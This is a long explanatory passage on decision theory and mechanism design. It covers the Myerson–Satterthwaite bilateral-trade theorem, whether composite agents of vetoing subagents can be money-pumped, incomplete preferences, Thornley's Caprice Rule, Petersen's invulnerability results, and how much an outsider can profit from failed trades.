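| Rule in the standard example | Chance of a sale | Expected gain | Unavoidable loss | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
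| Owner names a take-it-or-leave-it price | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Fixed price of 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.096 |
| Double auction, no-trade equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.141 |

These losses are averages over all types, so we can learn little about them from a single failed sale. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.45, the sale happens at a fixed price of 0.5 but not in the linear equilibrium, even though the linear equilibrium is better on average. Judging a composite agent therefore requires looking at the rule its subagents follow and how they behave across many cases.

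Accepting the further loss of 0.016 from a fixed price may also be reasonable. Kang and Vondrák point out that in the second-best mechanism, each subagent needs correct beliefs about the other's values and beliefs. At a fixed price, a subagent only has to know whether the item is worth more or less to it than the price. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who reason only a few steps ahead instead of working out an equilibrium. If nobody can observe how many steps each trader takes, the only incentive-compatible mechanisms are fixed prices, possibly chosen at random.

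The same thing happens if each subagent must do best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) explains that every budget-balanced mechanism that meets this stricter condition is a random choice among fixed prices. The paper also examines "burning" money, which means charging the buyer more than the owner receives. Under the ordinary definition of incentive compatibility, this never helps, so the owner and the buyer cannot reduce their unavoidable loss by giving money to an outsider. Under the stricter condition, burning money can help a great deal if the mechanism also uses randomisation, although it still can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the first-best gain.

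### How large the unavoidable loss can be

The 16% loss is specific to the standard example. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) settles the worst case by proving that the second-best gain is at least half of the first-best gain for any independent distributions with a finite first-best gain. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed fraction was between 0.317 and 0.736.

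The loss can come arbitrarily close to 50%. In Liu and colleagues' extreme cases, the owner's lowest possible value and the buyer's highest each have positive probability. The surplus from a sale between these two most eager types pays for sales in which only one of them is present. The subagents have to give up the gains from sales between less eager types.

Fixed prices offer no such guarantee when the two values come from different distributions. Babaioff and colleagues cite a proof that even the best fixed price may capture an arbitrarily small share of the first-best gain. If the theorem's assumptions about the subagents' values hold, private information alone can't explain why two subagents miss 90% of their possible gains. They may be using a poor rule or be stuck in a poor equilibrium.

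But the guarantee of one half fails if the owner knows something that affects the item's value to the buyer. Ausubel and colleagues discuss a case, based on George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which the owner's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is a fixed multiple of it. Suppose the multiple is 1.5. At a price of 0.6, only owners with values below 0.6 would sell. Their average value is 0.3, so the item would be worth 0.45 on average to the buyer, who would refuse to pay 0.6. The same problem arises at every price, and no other mechanism does better, so the two never trade, even though both know that a sale would always be worthwhile. Trade can be efficient only if the item is worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the owner.

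### When the theorem does not apply

If the ranges of c and v don't overlap, the subagents can trade efficiently at a fixed price. For example, if c is always below 0.4 and v is always above 0.6, a price of 0.5 suits every type, and neither side's report can change the price. This is why Wentworth's pepper example was easy to solve.

The theorem also applies only when the values are spread over whole intervals. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the item is worth 1 or 4 to the owner and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. A price of 2 produces a sale in the only case in which trade produces a gain. If values in between became even slightly possible, full efficiency would be impossible, although a price of 2 would still capture nearly all the gains. Separate values do not always make full efficiency possible. In Myerson's example with weak and strong traders, the plan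 with a 5/6 chance of a deal captures $33.33 of a possible $35, and no incentive-compatible plan with voluntary participation and a balanced budget captures more.

Unavoidable loss also requires private information on both sides. If everyone knows that c is 0.5, the subagents can agree on a price of 0.5 and let the buyer decide, which is efficient even though v is still private. If the owner sets the price instead, it will ask 0.75 and lose the sale whenever v is between 0.5 and 0.75. The rule causes that loss, since a fixed price of 0.5 would have avoided it. Ausubel and colleagues add that if the two know each other's values and are unsure only about how much delay hurts the other side, they can trade efficiently at any price between those values.

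Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may also be possible when c and v are correlated, which could matter for subagents that draw on the same evidence. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that each subagent's utility is the item's value plus its money. It assumes instead that the item is a normal good, one that people want more of as they become richer, and shows that efficient trade is possible if the subagents' utility functions don't respond too strongly to their private information.

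Taking away the right to refuse also makes full efficiency possible. The contract described earlier, which binds the subagents after they learn their types, achieves it without a sponsor. But under that contract a buyer with a value of 0 expects to lose 1/12, and so does an owner with a value of 1. Their expected losses add up to 1/6, the amount a sponsor would have had to pay.

A different division of ownership can achieve the same result without compulsion. The Ohio State University notes describe two people who each own half of the item, with values again uniform between 0 and 1. Both report their values, and the one with the higher report buys the other half for a third of that report. Neither owner knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so the temptation to understate their value balances the temptation to overstate it. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and owners expect to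 gain from taking part whatever their value. The expected gain is smallest, at 1/24, for an owner whose value is 0.5. Ausubel and colleagues report that in this example the two can also trade efficiently with unequal shares, as long as neither owns more than about 79% of the item.

The loss also shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. For a market where m owners and m buyers trade at a price that balances supply and demand, Ausubel and colleagues report that traders' exaggeration falls in proportion to 1/m and the inefficiency in proportion to 1/m². Ten times as many traders on each side would mean roughly a hundredth of the inefficiency. The standard example, with one owner and one buyer, is therefore close to a worst case for private goods. Unanimous funding of a public project, by contrast, becomes harder as the group grows.

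## Test the composite's choices for a money pump

The owner and the buyer miss some worthwhile sales even under the best available rule. Whether an outsider can also drain money from them depends on who must agree to any change.

### The consent argument

Suppose a composite agent passes through a series of situations, and each change needs the agreement of every subagent it affects.

1. Pick any subagent. A change that doesn't affect it leaves it as well off as before.
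2. A change that does affect it goes ahead only if it agrees, and it agrees only if it considers the new situation at least as good as the old one.
3. It judges every change by the same consistent preferences, so it considers the last situation at least as good as the first.
4. This is true of every subagent, so none of them ends up worse off than it started.

The composite can't be money-pumped, because a pump would have to leave at least one subagent worse off for certain. This holds even if the subagents don't know one another's types, bargain badly and don't share a goal. Hiding their values from one another can lead them to refuse good changes, but not to accept bad ones.

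The argument relies on several assumptions, the first of which is that each subagent has a veto. Suppose instead that three subagents decide by majority vote among X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer Z to X, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer X to Y. An outsider can therefore get majority approval to move them from X to Z to Y and back to X, charging each subagent a cent per step. They end up with X again, each three cents poorer, even though each subagent's preferences are consistent.

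Each subagent's preferences must also be consistent and stay fixed. If one subagent is Mr. S., who paid to cycle through three jobs, an outsider can pump him with his consent. Changing preferences can also lose money. Suppose an owner values an item at 0.5 and sells it for 0.6, then comes to value it at 0.8 and buys it back for 0.7. Each trade was an improvement by the owner's values at the time, but the owner ends up with the same item and 0.1 less money.

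The subagents must know what they are agreeing to. Otherwise, a buyer could consent to a loss, for example by paying 0.6 for an item that the outsider knows is broken.

Finally, the argument holds only if refusing an offer leaves everything as it was. Someone who threatens to smash the item unless the owner pays 0.1 can get the owner to agree to a change that leaves it worse off than before the threat. The argument also doesn't cover offers that bypass a subagent's consent.

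Subagents that plan ahead may accept a worse position for a while. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of people who dislike mushroom pizza but take one because they expect to meet vegetarians who will swap a sausage pizza for it. If no vegetarians come, they are left with the mushroom pizza, but that loss wasn't certain when they took it. A subagent that can foresee the whole series of offers can always keep its starting position by vetoing every change that affects it, so it has no reason to enter a series that is sure to leave it worse off.

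### An item that stays put

In the linear equilibrium of the double auction, a sale requires the buyer's value v to exceed the seller's value c by at least 1/4, whichever subagent starts with the item. When c and v differ by less than 1/4, which happens with probability 7/16, the item stays with the subagent that already has it. For example, if the values are 0.5 and 0.7, an outside observer would see the pair refuse to move the item in either direction.

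If the pair were indifferent about who has the item, any bonus for a sale, however small, would lead them to trade. Suppose an outsider publicly promises to pay the buyer a bonus s if the item sells. The buyer then bids more, but the owner also asks for more. In the new linear equilibrium, the item sells when v exceeds c by at least 1/4 − 3s/4, as long as the bonus is below 1/3. With c at 0.5 and v at 0.7, the item still doesn't sell if the bonus is less than about 0.067, so the pair isn't indifferent.

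Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this insensitivity to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. An agent with preferential gaps has incomplete preferences, which no single utility function can represent. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the dominant approach is to represent them with a set of utility functions. One option is then better than another only if every function ranks it higher. In a composite agent, each subagent can supply one of the functions.

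The owner and the buyer fit this description only when viewed from the outside. Both prefer a sale at 0.6 to no sale, so a composite agent that acted on every unanimous preference would make the sale. The gap in their behavior comes from hidden values rather than conflicting ones.

A single agent with a switching cost would behave much the same way. If that cost were 1/4, the agent would leave the item in place whenever the values differed by less than 1/4. A bonus can distinguish the single agent from the composite. With values of 0.5 and 0.7 and a bonus of 0.06, the single agent would move the item, because the total gain of 0.26 is more than its switching cost. The owner and the buyer still wouldn't trade, because the owner responds to the bonus by raising its price.

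Under either description, an outsider can't run a money pump on the composite. The item moves only if the values differ by at least 1/4, and then at most once, to the subagent that values it more. That subagent won't sell it back, and both gain from the sale. A fixed price of 0.5 is just as safe, although the item then doesn't move when both values are on the same side of 0.5, which happens half the time.

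### John and David order a pizza

Conflicting tastes can also leave a composite agent stuck, even when its members keep no secrets from each other. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine having to share a pizza. They receive a few offers to replace its topping with a randomly chosen one, and accept only if both prefer the new topping.

The table gives their utilities. Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The last two columns show the probability that they end up with each topping, with and without a contract explained below.

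| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, all three toppings would have equal utility, but both John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when one option is better than another and a third is comparable to neither, as they are here. They show that preferences without this pattern always fit a utility function.

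No outsider can pump this committee, but it misses an opportunity. If John let the pizza go from mushroom to anchovy, and David let it go from anchovy to pepperoni, both would be happier with the result. So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on the first change, and a random draw, made as soon as they sign, determines with a set probability whether David gives up his veto on the second.

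Wentworth and Lorell choose the probability so that anchovy remains as likely as before. If only John gave up his veto, the chance of anchovy would rise from 16.8% to 22.4%. If David also gave up his, it would fall to 15.2%. If David gives up his with probability 7/9, it stays at 16.8%. The contract then only moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, which gives John and David an expected gain of 0.048 each.

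Whatever the outcome of the draw, John and David end up with joint preferences that a utility function can represent. If David gives up his veto, their joint ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy tie for second. John would then be 0.064 worse off than if he had never signed, so the contract has to bind him after the draw.

This is a general feature of groups that agree to gambles. In Soares's million-dollar example, Alice and Bob both welcomed an agreement with two possible outcomes, each of which one of them would have vetoed. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom that rules this out, under which an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options,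 this axiom conflicts with Independence, one of the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. It recommends giving up Independence. A composite agent whose subagents vote by expected utility keeps Independence and violates the new axiom. It can accept a gamble and then want to undo it, whatever the result.

### What hidden information does to the contract

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected, citing Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, that subagents may have no incentive to sign even a free contract. But hidden values don't block the pizza contract the way they block the sale of the item. Each member's gain is 0.048 times his utility for pepperoni minus his utility for mushroom, so anyone who prefers pepperoni gains, however slight the preference. The probability of 7/9 depends only on the rankings and the offers, so neither member has to reveal how strongly he feels.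 The contract is like a sale at a price of 0.5 when everyone knows that the owner values the item below 0.4 and the buyer values it above 0.6.

The random draw is essential to this because it protects David without anyone having to ask how much he values anchovy. With the utilities in the table, he would gain even if he gave up his veto for certain. But if he valued anchovy at 10 and sausage at 11, giving it up for certain would leave him 0.08 worse off, because the small drop in the chance of anchovy would outweigh his gain from pepperoni.

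Hidden rankings are more of a problem. Suppose John doesn't know whether David prefers mushroom or pepperoni. If David's utilities were 2 for mushroom, 1 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, the same contract would leave him worse off by 0.048, so he would want compensation for signing. But he could demand the same compensation even if he preferred pepperoni and would have signed for nothing. John would therefore have to risk either paying unnecessarily or losing the deal.

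When John and David have different beliefs about future offers, whether a contract suits both can again depend on the hidden strength of their preferences. Suppose John still thinks that all five toppings are equally likely, while David thinks that nobody will offer cheese and that pepperoni is twice as likely as each of the other three. The probability that keeps the chance of anchovy unchanged is then 78% under John's beliefs but 5/14, or about 36%, under David's. With the utilities in the table, a probability of 50% would still suit both. But if David loved anchovy enough, he would reject anything above 36%, and if John hated it enough, he would reject anything below 78%. So no such contract is safe for every type, even if John gives up his own veto only part of the time.

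They may also fail to agree on which contract to sign, even if their beliefs match. If John is certain to give up his veto, neither is worse off in expectation as long as David gives up his with a probability between 4/9 and 1. At 4/9, David gains 0.072 and John gains nothing. At 1, David gains 0.032 and John gains 0.08. John therefore has a reason to exaggerate his dislike of anchovy, and David his love of it.

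Wentworth and Lorell make an exception in their argument for bargaining breakdowns of this kind. Here, both would accept the contract with a probability of 7/9 if it were the only one on offer, so a breakdown is avoidable despite their private information. If they held out for better terms and signed nothing, they would fail the attainable-gain standard but still meet the sure-loss standard, because their vetoes would remain in place.

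### Souring and sweetening

Decision theorists test incomplete preferences with two short sequences of offers, one of which is the single-souring money pump. Let A and B be options with a preferential gap between them, and let A− be a slightly worse version of A. An agent that has A can swap it for B and then swap B for A−. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

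*Money-Pump Arguments* calls a pump like this non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit each swap but don't require it. Gustafsson considers such pumps an implausible way to make money. The agent might well stop at B, and the outsider would then have only swapped one item for another.

A single-sweetening sequence offers an agent that holds A a swap to B, and then a swap from B to A+. An agent that refuses to swap without a definite preference keeps A and misses A+. The pizza committee does this when A is mushroom, B is anchovy and A+ is pepperoni. The same refusal protects it from the souring version, where the second offer is to swap back to mushroom for a cent, because John has already blocked the swap to anchovy.

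Gustafsson also constructs a forcing pump, which he calls the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose a single agent has a mushroom pizza, has a preferential gap between mushroom and anchovy, and knows that it will receive up to four offers. The sequence ends as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep the mushroom pizza.
2. Pay two cents and keep the mushroom pizza.
3. Switch to anchovy for free.
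4. Switch to anchovy and pay one cent.

The agent could keep the mushroom pizza for free by refusing all four offers. But Gustafsson argues that it should avoid any path that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. If it reaches the fourth offer, it might accept and get anchovy less a cent. It should therefore accept the third offer, which gives it anchovy for free. The second offer is then effectively a choice between mushroom less two cents and anchovy, and the agent might take either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost it two cents and can't lead to anything it prefers to mushroom less one cent, so it should pay the one cent immediately.

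Gustafsson rejects the objection that the agent can skip this precaution and choose well when the fourth offer comes, on the grounds that whether it is rational to turn down the first offer can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. But the pump fails against John and David in any case, because John isn't choosing arbitrarily. He strictly prefers mushroom to anchovy, so he vetoes the third and fourth offers. Both can foresee that they will keep the mushroom pizza for free if they refuse to pay, so they also refuse the first two offers.

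They are safe because they already have a mushroom pizza, which they keep if they disagree. If the kitchen forces them to choose between two new pizzas, their vetoes can't settle the choice. They might toss a coin every time they disagree, and two unlucky tosses could take them through the souring sequence to an outcome that both like less than A. A composite agent with no status quo to fall back on needs some other rule.

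### Thornley's Caprice Rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule for agents with incomplete preferences, partly because he hopes to use such preferences to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it trades A for B, it may keep B but may not then trade B for A−.

Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because A is no longer available when the agent chooses between B and A−, so only B and A− should matter, and the agent prefers neither to the other. Thornley responds, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, that the earlier plan serves only as a tie-breaker. An agent with cyclic preferences can also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but unlike an agent with incomplete preferences, it must at some point choose something it likes less than the alternative.

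The sweetening sequence requires foresight. An agent that knows it will be offered A+ can avoid ending up with A by planning to swap A for B and then choose between B and A+. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. John and David, for example, have to decide about the anchovy before they know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni.

Thornley replied that the agent can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of being offered A+ and thinks it would accept half the time. Swapping A for B then gives it a 25% chance of A+ and a 75% chance of B. If it prefers this lottery to A, it swaps. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated, because Thornley counts a strategy as dominated only if the agent prefers the lottery that another available strategy would give it.

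Another commenter wanted a stricter test. However the chances fall, an agent that keeps A never gets something it prefers to what swapping would have given it, and sometimes gets something worse. But Thornley showed that this test would lead to cyclic preferences. Let B+ and B− be slightly better and worse versions of B, with gaps between every version of A and every version of B. The stricter test would require the agent to prefer

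- B to a lottery between B− and A+,
- that lottery to A,
- A to a lottery between A− and B+, and
- that second lottery to B.

In each comparison, the favoured option is better in one case and incomparable in the other. An agent that passed the test would have a cycle that an outsider could exploit.

A forecast alone is not enough for a committee to agree to the swap. According to the table, John values a 25% chance of pepperoni and a 75% chance of anchovy at 1.5, and mushroom at 2, so he would veto the swap. Even if David promised to accept any offer of pepperoni, the 50% chance of an offer would only let John break even.

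### Petersen's theorem and the replies

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned this kind of argument into formal results. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also avoids non-forcing pumps and so never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Petersen's main condition, Suzumura consistency, rules out any cycle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires this consistency but not complete preferences. Bradley's choice rule, Strong Maximality, eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen proves that an agent that meets the condition and follows this rule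 can't be exploited when it faces no uncertainty, even if it never looks ahead. If every subagent's preferences meet the condition, so do the composite's unanimous preferences.

To make the agent opportunistic, Petersen adds a tie-breaker similar to the Caprice Rule. The agent may choose any currently acceptable plan unless it previously preferred another currently acceptable plan to it. He calls this rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. It never requires the agent to act against its preferences, and he proves that an agent using it with backward induction is opportunistic even under uncertainty. He says Wentworth and Lorell reached a different conclusion because they assumed an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

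Petersen also asks whether repeated choices would gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, a process he calls trammelling. He argues that this can't happen if the agent foresees all its possible choices. Some trammelling can occur if options appear that it had never considered, but he proves a limit for cases where the options fall into separate classes, with every option comparable to the others in its class and to none outside it. In those cases, the agent still chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

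Wentworth replied in the comments that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the beginning and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again, but an agent that strictly preferred B never would. They were partly asking different questions, since Wentworth cared about what the agent would do after it had settled on a plan, and Petersen about which plans it was willing to choose.

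Petersen also pointed out in the same discussion that a group agent made of subagents differs from a single agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they will be able to swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. If they are treated as a single agent, Dynamic Strong Maximality allows them to stop at anchovy, because the committee as a whole doesn't rank anchovy below mushroom or pepperoni. But John's utility would have fallen from 2 to 1, and David would have no reason to go on to pepperoni. John could safely agree to the anchovy only if David had already made a binding promise to accept the pepperoni.

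## Calculate what an outsider without inside knowledge can earn

A composite agent whose subagents can each refuse any change is safe from money pumps, but an outsider may still earn something from the sales that the subagents fail to make. The amount depends on what the subagents would do without the outsider. Suppose the outsider knows only that c and v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which is also what each subagent knows about the other. The outsider sees neither the values nor the prices that the owner and the buyer name to each other.

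### When the subagents can trade only through a broker

Myerson and Satterthwaite end their paper with the case where the owner and the buyer can deal with each other only through a broker. The broker can collect money from either side or pay it out, but cannot keep the item. Both subagents tell the broker how much they value the item, and the broker decides whether it changes hands, what the buyer pays and what the owner receives.

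After rents, a sale contributes 2(v − c) − 1 to the budget, which the broker keeps here. A broker that wants only profit therefore arranges a sale only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2. It pays the owner v − 1/2 and charges the buyer c + 1/2. The owner's report doesn't affect the price it receives, because v − 1/2 is the highest value it could have reported and still sold the item. Exaggerating can only lose the owner worthwhile sales. For the same reason, the buyer gains nothing by understating its value.

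For example, if c is 0.2 and v is 0.9, the broker pays the owner 0.4, charges the buyer 0.7 and keeps 0.3. The owner and the buyer gain 0.2 each. The broker's margin on a sale is 1 − (v − c), so it earns most when v − c is just large enough for a sale to happen. A sale happens with probability 1/8 and the margin on a sale averages 1/3, so the broker's expected profit is 1/24, or about 0.042.

These sales produce a total gain of 1/12, half of the first-best gain of 1/6. The broker takes 1/24 and the subagents share the other 1/24. Under the second-best rule they would have shared 9/64, more than three times as much. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) proves that a profit-maximising broker achieves at least half of the first-best gain whenever both values are uniform, whatever their ranges, so no uniform case yields a smaller share of the first-best gain than the standard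 example.

A broker doesn't need reports. It can offer the owner 1/3, ask the buyer for 2/3, and complete the deal if both accept. Both accept with probability 1/9, so the broker earns 1/27 on average, only 11% less than with the best mechanism. Posted prices can work even for a broker that doesn't know the distributions. According to *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker*, a simple mechanism based on a single sample achieves at least a twelfth of the first-best gain.

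Since the subagents could not trade before, every type expects to do at least as well with the broker as without it. The 1/24 is a steep fee for a service. Myerson and Satterthwaite attribute the profit to the broker's control over the trading channel, and they point out that a broker must restrict trade to profit from that control. If the subagents had been using a double auction, they would have no reason to let the broker shut it down, because they would lose about 0.099 on average.

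### When they already use the second-best rule

Now suppose the owner and the buyer use a double auction and play its linear equilibrium. An outsider proposes to replace it with another mechanism, which could involve posted prices, lotteries, insurance or several rounds of offers. If every type of owner and buyer expects to do at least as well under the replacement, so that they all accept it, the outsider cannot expect a profit.

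1. Let π be the outsider's expected profit. The gain from all the sales under the replacement goes to the outsider, the owner and the buyer, so it equals π plus what the two subagents expect to gain.
2. The subagents together expect at least 9/64, because no type accepts less than it had before. The total gain is therefore at least 9/64 + π.
3. Suppose the outsider hands π back as a fixed payment, half to each subagent. A fixed payment gives nobody a new reason to lie or to refuse. The subagents now receive the whole gain, and on average no money enters or leaves.
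4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when payments balance on average, another payment scheme can support the same sales and make the buyer's payment equal the owner's receipt every time.
5. The result would be an incentive-compatible, voluntary and budget-balanced mechanism worth at least 9/64 + π. But no such mechanism is worth more than 9/64, so π cannot be positive.

The argument doesn't depend on the values being uniform. If the subagents already have the most valuable rule that their private information allows, an outsider can't profit from replacing it without making some type worse off.

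In the standard example, the subagents would lose at least $1.50 for every dollar that the outsider earns. The outsider has to cancel some sales to free up money. Cancelling loses the least gain per dollar freed when v exceeds c by just over 1/4. Each of these sales creates a gain of about $0.25 but costs the budget about $0.50, so cancelling two of them moves about $1 from the subagents to the outsider and destroys about $0.50 in gains.

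### When they use a fixed price

Suppose instead that the subagents trade at a fixed price of 1/2 or not at all. A buyer with v above 1/2 finds a willing owner half the time, so it expects to gain (v − 1/2)/2. Under the second-best rule it would expect (v − 1/4)²/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

(v − 1/4)²/2 − (v − 1/2)/2 = (v − 3/4)²/2,

which is never negative. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 never buy at the fixed price but sometimes buy under the second-best rule, and buyers below 1/4 never buy under either. The second-best rule is therefore at least as good for every type of buyer. The same is true of owners, whose advantage is (c − 1/4)²/2 when c is below 1/2.

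An outsider could thus propose the second-best rule and expect everyone to agree. If it charged for the improvement, it could earn at most 1/64, because the total gain rises only from 1/8 to 9/64. In practice it would earn less, because a buyer with a value of 3/4 gains nothing from the switch and would refuse to pay, and the outsider can't tell what the buyer's value is.

The outsider can still make a profit by proposing a different rule:

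- If c is below 1/2 and v is above 1/2, the item sells only when the gap is at least 1/6.
- If both values are on the same side of 1/2, the item sells when the gap is at least 1/3.

The sales that this rule cancels had cost more in rents than they brought in, so dropping them saves 7/648 on average. The sales that it adds cost 4/648, which leaves the outsider 1/216, or about 0.005. Buyers with values between 2/3 and 5/6 do as well as they did at the fixed price, all other buyers above 1/3 do slightly better, and buyers below 1/3 still never trade. An owner with value v fares the same as a buyer with value 1 − v. No replacement that every type would accept earns the outsider more.

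Even this profit may not last, because subagents that learn about the second-best rule can adopt it and drop the outsider. But some may stay with a fixed price because they need a budget-balanced rule under which honesty is best whatever the other reports. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a mechanism that gives up exact balance and yields more expected gains than any fixed price. If such a mechanism collects more from the buyer than it pays the owner, returning the difference to the subagents could disturb their incentives, so it may be useful to have an outsider take it.

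### When the outsider arrives after a breakdown

In the next case, an outsider turns up unexpectedly just after the owner and the buyer have failed to agree in a double auction. It hasn't seen their prices, but it knows the item is unsold, which means v exceeds c by less than 1/4. It offers the owner a little less than 1/2, asks the buyer for a little more than 1/2, and completes the deal only if both accept.

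Suppose the subagents respond naively: each accepts any price that is better for it than no sale, without holding out for a better offer or considering what the offer might reveal. If the outsider's two prices are s apart, both subagents accept when c is below 1/2 − s/2 and v is above 1/2 + s/2. The probability that the auction fails and both accept is (1/4 − s)²/2, so the outsider's expected profit is s(1/4 − s)²/2. This is highest when s is 1/12. The outsider then buys at 0.458 and sells at 0.542, completes a deal with probability 1/72, and earns 1/864 on average, or about 0.0012.

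Suppose c is 0.42 and v is 0.6. In the auction the owner asks 0.53 and the buyer bids 0.483, so they fail to trade. If they then accept the outsider's offers, the owner gains 0.038, the buyer 0.058 and the outsider 0.083. But if c is 0.5 and v is 0.7, the owner refuses the outsider's offer of 0.458 and keeps the item. Overall, these deals recover about a tenth of the gains that the auction missed.

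The profit is so small partly because, when an auction fails, the buyer values the item more than the owner does only about 30% of the time. The outsider must also be able to make each half of the deal conditional on the other. If it had to buy the item before knowing whether the buyer would take it, it would buy about 22% of the time and resell only about one in sixteen of those purchases.

### Why expected offers change the bargaining

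The outsider's expected profit of 1/864 depends on its offers being a surprise. If both subagents know in advance that the outsider will make the same two offers after any failed auction, their best asks and bids change. An owner with a value of 0.3 would otherwise ask 0.45. Now it may still be able to sell for 0.458 if the auction fails, so a high ask is less risky. If the buyer bids as before, the owner does best to ask 5/9, or about 0.556, as does every owner with a value between 1/8 and 11/24. Likewise, if the owner asks as before, every buyer with a value between 13/24 and 7/8 does best to lower its bid to 4/9.

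If both sides reason this way, an owner who asks 5/9 will often meet a buyer who bids 4/9. When c is 0.3 and v is 0.7, the two used to trade at 0.50 and gain 0.2 each. Now their auction fails, they trade through the outsider, and they gain only 0.158 each. Other sales no longer happen. When c is 0.5 and v is 0.8, the buyer used to bid 0.617, which met the owner's ask of 0.583. The buyer now bids 0.444, and the owner won't accept the outsider's later offer of 0.458.

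The outsider's expected profit rises eightfold, to 1/108, or about 0.009, while the owner and the buyer together lose about 0.015 on average. These figures reflect first reactions, and the subagents might adjust further. But in any equilibrium they reach, the outsider's profit and the subagents' gains can't add up to more than 9/64, because the zero-profit argument also covers a double auction followed by an expected offer. So compared with a double auction that nobody can follow up, the subagents lose at least as much as an expected outsider earns. The 9/64 limit didn't apply to the surprise offer because the subagents chose their prices without taking it into account.

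Pratt and Zeckhauser's second-best plan for dividing several goods also depends on a commitment not to renegotiate, and they compare the situation to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, one box holds $1,000 and a second holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being that predicts choices has put the million in the second box only if it predicted that you would leave the first. The money is already in place when you choose, so taking both seems safe, yet people who reason this way tend to find the second box empty. Similarly, once a bargain has failed, turning down the outsider can't make the earlier reports more honest, but the subagents report more honestly if everyone knows beforehand that they will turn the outsider down.

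Neeman and Pavlov (2010), in *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design*, consider participants who can't commit to refusing later proposals. They look for rules whose results would survive any such proposal put to a vote. When each participant's payoff depends only on its own private information, they find that only fully efficient rules survive, because any missed gain gives someone a reason to propose a change. In their example of a buyer and a seller with independent private values, none of these rules also satisfies voluntary participation. If such a pair can't commit to refusing later proposals, it has no voluntary rule that is sure to stay in place.

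The composite agent is in a better position if only one subagent has private information. In Evans and Reiche (2013), *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, one party's preferences are known, and that party may propose a new mechanism after the original one has run. For a large class of rules, the original mechanism produces the same result whether or not renegotiation is possible. When it is possible, the informed party doesn't report its exact type but chooses at random among reports that don't exceed it. Each report therefore reveals only a minimum for the true type, and the other party never finds it worthwhile to propose a different mechanism. However, the new proposals in this model come from one of the two parties, and an outsider seeking its own profit might behave differently.

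The subagents could try to bind themselves by contract. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, consider a clause that makes the parties pay a large sum to a third party if they renegotiate. They point out that if the clause works, the parties never renegotiate and the third party receives nothing, so it would accept a small fee to cancel the contract. The clause therefore protects the subagents only if nobody can bribe the third party.

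### When the outsider proposes a new rule before the bargaining

An outsider who arrives before the auction can ask the subagents to vote on a replacement rule. A rule that is durable in Holmstrom and Myerson's sense would survive any such vote, even if the proposer were neutral and wanted no fee. An outsider who wants a fee has a harder task. Crawford reformulates durability to allow for information that leaks while the parties bargain over which rule to use, and finds that some procedures can still reach incentive-efficient outcomes.

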